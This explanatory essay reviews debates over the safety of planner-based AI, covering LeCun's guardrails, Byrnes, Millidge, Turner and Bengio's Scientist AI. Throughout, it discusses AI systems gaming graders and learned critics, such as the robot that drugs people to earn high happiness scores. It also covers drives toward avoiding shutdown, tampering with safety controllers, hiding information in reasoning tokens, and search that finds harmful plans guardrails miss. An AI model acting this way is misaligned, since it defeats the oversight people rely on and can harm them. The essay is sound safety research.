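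The claim that language models have no objectives is only partly right. A pure language model doesn't search when it runs, as LeCun points out in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), but its next-token probabilities still encode an energy over whole texts. Most chatbots have also been trained towards a reward with reinforcement learning. In the promise test, the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed its grader wanted, and emulating the people who wrote its training text doesn't explain that.

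LeCun's better argument is that training cannot cover every question. Developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, he says, but it may answer unusual ones outside the training set with nonsense. A safety rule learned in training could fail in the same way, whereas a planner evaluates its guardrail on every plan it considers.

However, the system only has to obey a guardrail if the guardrail is a hard constraint or a penalty too large for the other terms to outweigh. Even then, the planner checks predicted states, not real ones, and planners can exploit errors in their world models. The guardrail also has to express what the designers mean. LeCun's own comparisons suggest that guardrails would not make safety certain. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the risk to that of air travel, where safety depends on careful engineering and regulation. According to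 The Decoder, he also likens guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution gave humans, which people override fairly often.

### Byrnes on the intrinsic cost

Byrnes asks what designers should put in the intrinsic cost. In his paper, LeCun suggests terms resembling hunger, pain and curiosity, along with terms that favour praise from people and joy in those nearby.

Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity all work against human control because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. He says removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also favour those steps. Curiosity can also conflict more directly with a guardrail. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun suggests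 that a system should try actions whose outcomes it can't predict reliably and learn from the results, but a cautious guardrail would block many of those actions.

The terms in the objective that concern people are hard to write. Byrnes imagines that designers have people score video frames for signs of human happiness, train a network on the scores and freeze it. A robot could get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It could also make films of happy people and adjust the textures until the network gave them extremely high scores.

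The critic can also be wrong. It learns from situations the system has experienced, but the planner also uses it to judge plans unlike any of them, such as those involving new technology. A planner that considers enough unusual plans will tend to find ones whose cost the critic underestimates.

One commenter objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the world model's internal variables as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this may make labelling harder, and that those variables change as the world model learns while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. For example, suppose a world model represents a scene by two numbers, the distance to the nearest person and the battery level, and a fixed cost penalizes low values of the first. If further training swaps the two numbers throughout the model, its predictions remain just as accurate, but the cost now penalizes a low battery instead of closeness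 to a person. Freezing the world model would prevent this but also stop the system from learning.

The technical results support Byrnes's worry about learned costs. Molecule generators exploited a reward model's errors on unfamiliar molecules, and a planner's learned distance sometimes led it away from its goal. The damage from such errors depends on the search, since planners that averaged several good candidates mostly avoided the worst ones. None of these experiments tests whether anyone could write an intrinsic cost that makes a system care about people. Byrnes, who works on this problem, says only that nobody knows how to write one.

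Roman Leventov proposed repairing the architecture with an "altruism controller". This module would record how much of a plan's appeal usually comes from terms about people and how much from instrumental terms such as power and resources. If instrumental terms made up an unusually large share of a plan's appeal, the system would plan again at a higher level or reconfigure its actor. Leventov acknowledged that the controller could fail and that the system could tamper with it. The controller also wouldn't catch the heroin plan, because that plan scores well on the terms about people.

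Leventov also suggested adding critics that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science and reasoning. Byrnes answered that he wouldn't know what code to write for this even if only one person's opinion counted. Byrnes has his own plan for similar systems, but writes in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* that he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

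Byrnes does see one advantage in this kind of architecture over a language model, which has no separate world model and critic. Even if both are unreadable networks, engineers know where each is stored, what it does and how training updates it, so they can change one without the other.

### Millidge on direct and amortized optimizers

Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, argues that direct and amortized optimizers fail differently. A direct optimizer with enough computation can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its reward function. An amortized optimizer learns a distribution over solutions from a dataset, and extra computation only helps it fit that distribution better. If the distribution gives little probability to unsafe outputs, a better fit should make the model safer. The main danger is then misgeneralization,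 where the model gives unsafe outputs more probability than the data warrant.

In experiments, direct optimization has departed from familiar behaviour. For example, exact search returned empty translations. But the departure can be limited, as the cap on best-of-N shows.

The claim that amortized models stay near their data fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning. Millidge counts policies trained by reinforcement learning as amortized, but such a policy generates its own training data and can move much farther from its starting point than best-of-N can. One commenter argued that a policy with enough computation to explore widely will find the same unwanted solutions as a direct optimizer. Someone would then have to remove those solutions from the training data, which could be as hard as keeping a search from finding them.

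A model that perfectly fits mostly safe data can still produce unsafe text after an unusual prompt. Suppose one text in a million is unsafe, and all the unsafe texts share an opening that appears in only two texts in a million. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would almost never write an unsafe text unprompted, but a user who supplied the opening would get an unsafe continuation half the time.

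Millidge also expected scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computation, to help describe how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. A commenter pointed out that these laws describe performance on data like the training data. Nobody can list all the ways future inputs might differ from that data, so it is unclear what the laws could predict about them.

Another objection is that an amortized model might contain a direct optimizer. Millidge acknowledged this but thought it would be hard within one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token, because a pass has a fixed length and no mechanism for branching search. Critics answered that nobody knows what a search requires, and that imitating people who plan, as language models do, may involve something close to search. Others replied that a network can learn shortcuts that look goal-directed without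 searching.

Search across many forward passes is easier to imagine, since each token becomes input to the next pass. A 100-layer network applies at most 100 layers in sequence to produce one token, but if it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the sequence can be a million layers long. Millidge noted that a model could hide information for later passes in the tokens it writes. Now that many models reason at length before they answer, the fixed length of a single pass is much weaker evidence against search. The evidence for search inside trained networks remains indirect, so this part of the dispute is open.

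### Turner on grading plans

Turner's objection applies to any system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose designers want diamonds, and the grader gives a smart person's best guess of how many diamonds a plan would produce. A perfectly trained actor then looks for the plan with the highest guess, not the plan that would produce the most diamonds. Some possible plans would fool the grader into an enormous guess, and a more capable actor is more likely to find them.

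How serious this is depends on the grader's errors. Independent errors with light tails mostly just inflate the scores, but the overoptimization experiments showed that learned reward models can have more damaging errors.

Turner would prefer to train an agent to have values that steer its planning, as a liking for sweets steers a child's. The agent uses its values to choose plans but doesn't search for whatever activates those values most strongly. An agent that cared about diamonds would avoid plans likely to fool it about diamonds, because those plans wouldn't produce any. On this view, the agent's values don't have to be reliable for every conceivable plan.

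A critic replied that training could instil slightly wrong values, and that a capable agent pursuing them would also select strongly for the wrong thing. The critic also argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because the outcome depends on how the agent generated those plans. For example, if 1% of an actor's proposals contain a flaw that the grader rates very highly, choosing the best of three gives a flawed plan about 3% of the time. If earlier training against the same grader has raised the share of flawed proposals to 30%, this happens about 66% of the time.

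The studies of reward-seeking support the critic, because they suggest that moving the grader from inference to training doesn't guarantee that the model learns the intended value. None of the experiments described so far tests Turner's more hopeful claim, that an agent with roughly right values would protect them from its own planning.

### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio traces the danger to training. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that imitating people gives language models human drives such as self-preservation, while reinforcement learning rewards them for steering events. He wants to build a predictor with no preference about what happens. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares such a predictor to the laws of physics, which can be used to make predictions but don't favour particular outcomes.

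The design, called Scientist AI, separates what people write from what is true. Most training text becomes a record that someone made a claim, such as "this person wrote that the Earth is flat". The claim itself becomes a hypothesis, and the network learns to assign it a probability based on how well it helps explain all the data. Users can then ask what shape the Earth is, rather than what a person would write about it.

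Training has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers can train and select predictors only by how well they explain a fixed dataset, not by what happens after deployment. Bengio says that even rewarding accurate forecasts would be dangerous, because a system could improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail program that runs outside the predictor. The program uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if an answer is released and if it is withheld. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. With α = 1, the program blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, which increases the log-odds by 1.1, but allows one that raises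 it from 40% to 50%, which increases them by only 0.4.

Small increases can also add up. Ten answers that each add 0.9 would all pass the check but together multiply the odds of harm by about 8,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the total risk would be acceptable if the predictor were exactly right.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of harm above a set limit despite the guardrail:

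probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Among randomly initialized networks, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share at any level. The original share at each level is at most R, and training multiplies it by at most C, so the share after training is at most C × R. The average over all levels is therefore also at most C × R.

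If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. With the same R and a C of 10¹², the theorem would not limit the chance at all. Nobody has measured either number, so the safety case rests on arguments that both are small.

In the interview, Bengio asks, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" But R also covers random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one, and these would be highly capable. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare even among these, because serious harm would require coordinated errors on many safety questions. However, errors in real networks tend to follow patterns. For example, a single phrase expressing uncertainty made several reward models misjudge many correct answers. Such patterns weaken the comparison with random mistakes, but they don't show that training would produce errors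 that add up to a particular harm.

Consequence-invariance also leaves some steering possible. In one of the paper's examples, predictions influence a random walk along a line. A predictor with the required symmetry can still steer the walk towards 0, which is its own mirror image, but it can't steer the walk towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, presents the paper as a formal safety case. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, adversarial prompts, honest mistakes caused by missing data, or agents built on top of the predictor. Designers must also define the harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition that withstood optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own, but say the guardrail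 doesn't need a perfect definition. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the design would still produce the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI.

LeCun's objection that a system without an objective can't do anything useful mostly doesn't apply to this proposal. The predictor has a training objective, and when it is part of an agent, the surrounding program supplies the goals. LeCun and Bengio both want a model that predicts consequences, with explicit goals and guardrails around it. They disagree more about how to write the guardrails. LeCun wants them hard-coded into the objective. Bengio thinks it is essentially impossible to write a formula for harm to people, so he would describe the harm in ordinary language and have the predictor estimate its probability, giving less certain answers when the description is ambiguous.

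### When a language model proposes and a search selects

Many systems now combine the two designs. A language model writes several candidates and a second network picks one, which LeCun calls "a very primitive form" of search. Millidge expected such hybrids, mostly amortized, because a learned model can propose good options with little computation. Whether a hybrid stays near its training data depends on how much it selects among candidates. As with quantilizers, even mild selection compounds when the system repeats it at every step.

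A hybrid also lets developers add LeCun's kind of guardrail to an existing language model. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trained a safety filter that works on learned representations and corrects an agent's actions when they would lead to unsafe outcomes. In simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks, the filter achieved better safety and task performance than filters that only flag and block outputs. Training it required simulators with reliable safety signals, and each filter enforces one fixed safety specification.

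*SafePred* (2026) used language models as world models to predict the risks of actions by agents that operate computers. This made the agents safer, but an analysis of the failures found that such guardrails are limited by their reasoning and by the safety policy they are given. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), giving a world model's predictions more influence over an agent did not steadily improve safety. Letting the predictions constrain actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. This approach also took much more computation and could reduce task completion. These results support LeCun's claim that checking predicted outcomes at inference can help, but not his claim that safety follows by construction.

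A stronger search also makes an agent more likely to choose a harmful plan that its guardrail missed. Suppose 1% of an agent's plans are harmful, these plans score best on its task, and the guardrail has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. If the agent considers 1,000 plans, about ten are harmful, and the chance that the guardrail misses at least one is 40%. If it considers 10,000, the chance is over 99%.

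Bengio accepts this part of Turner's argument. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that an agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to find the guardrail's errors, and he calls the fully adversarial case hopeless. He proposes training one network to do both jobs and avoiding optimizing the agent's choices where the guardrail is uncertain. This would help with errors where the network can recognize its uncertainty, but the guardrail could still approve a harmful action if it confidently underestimated the harm.
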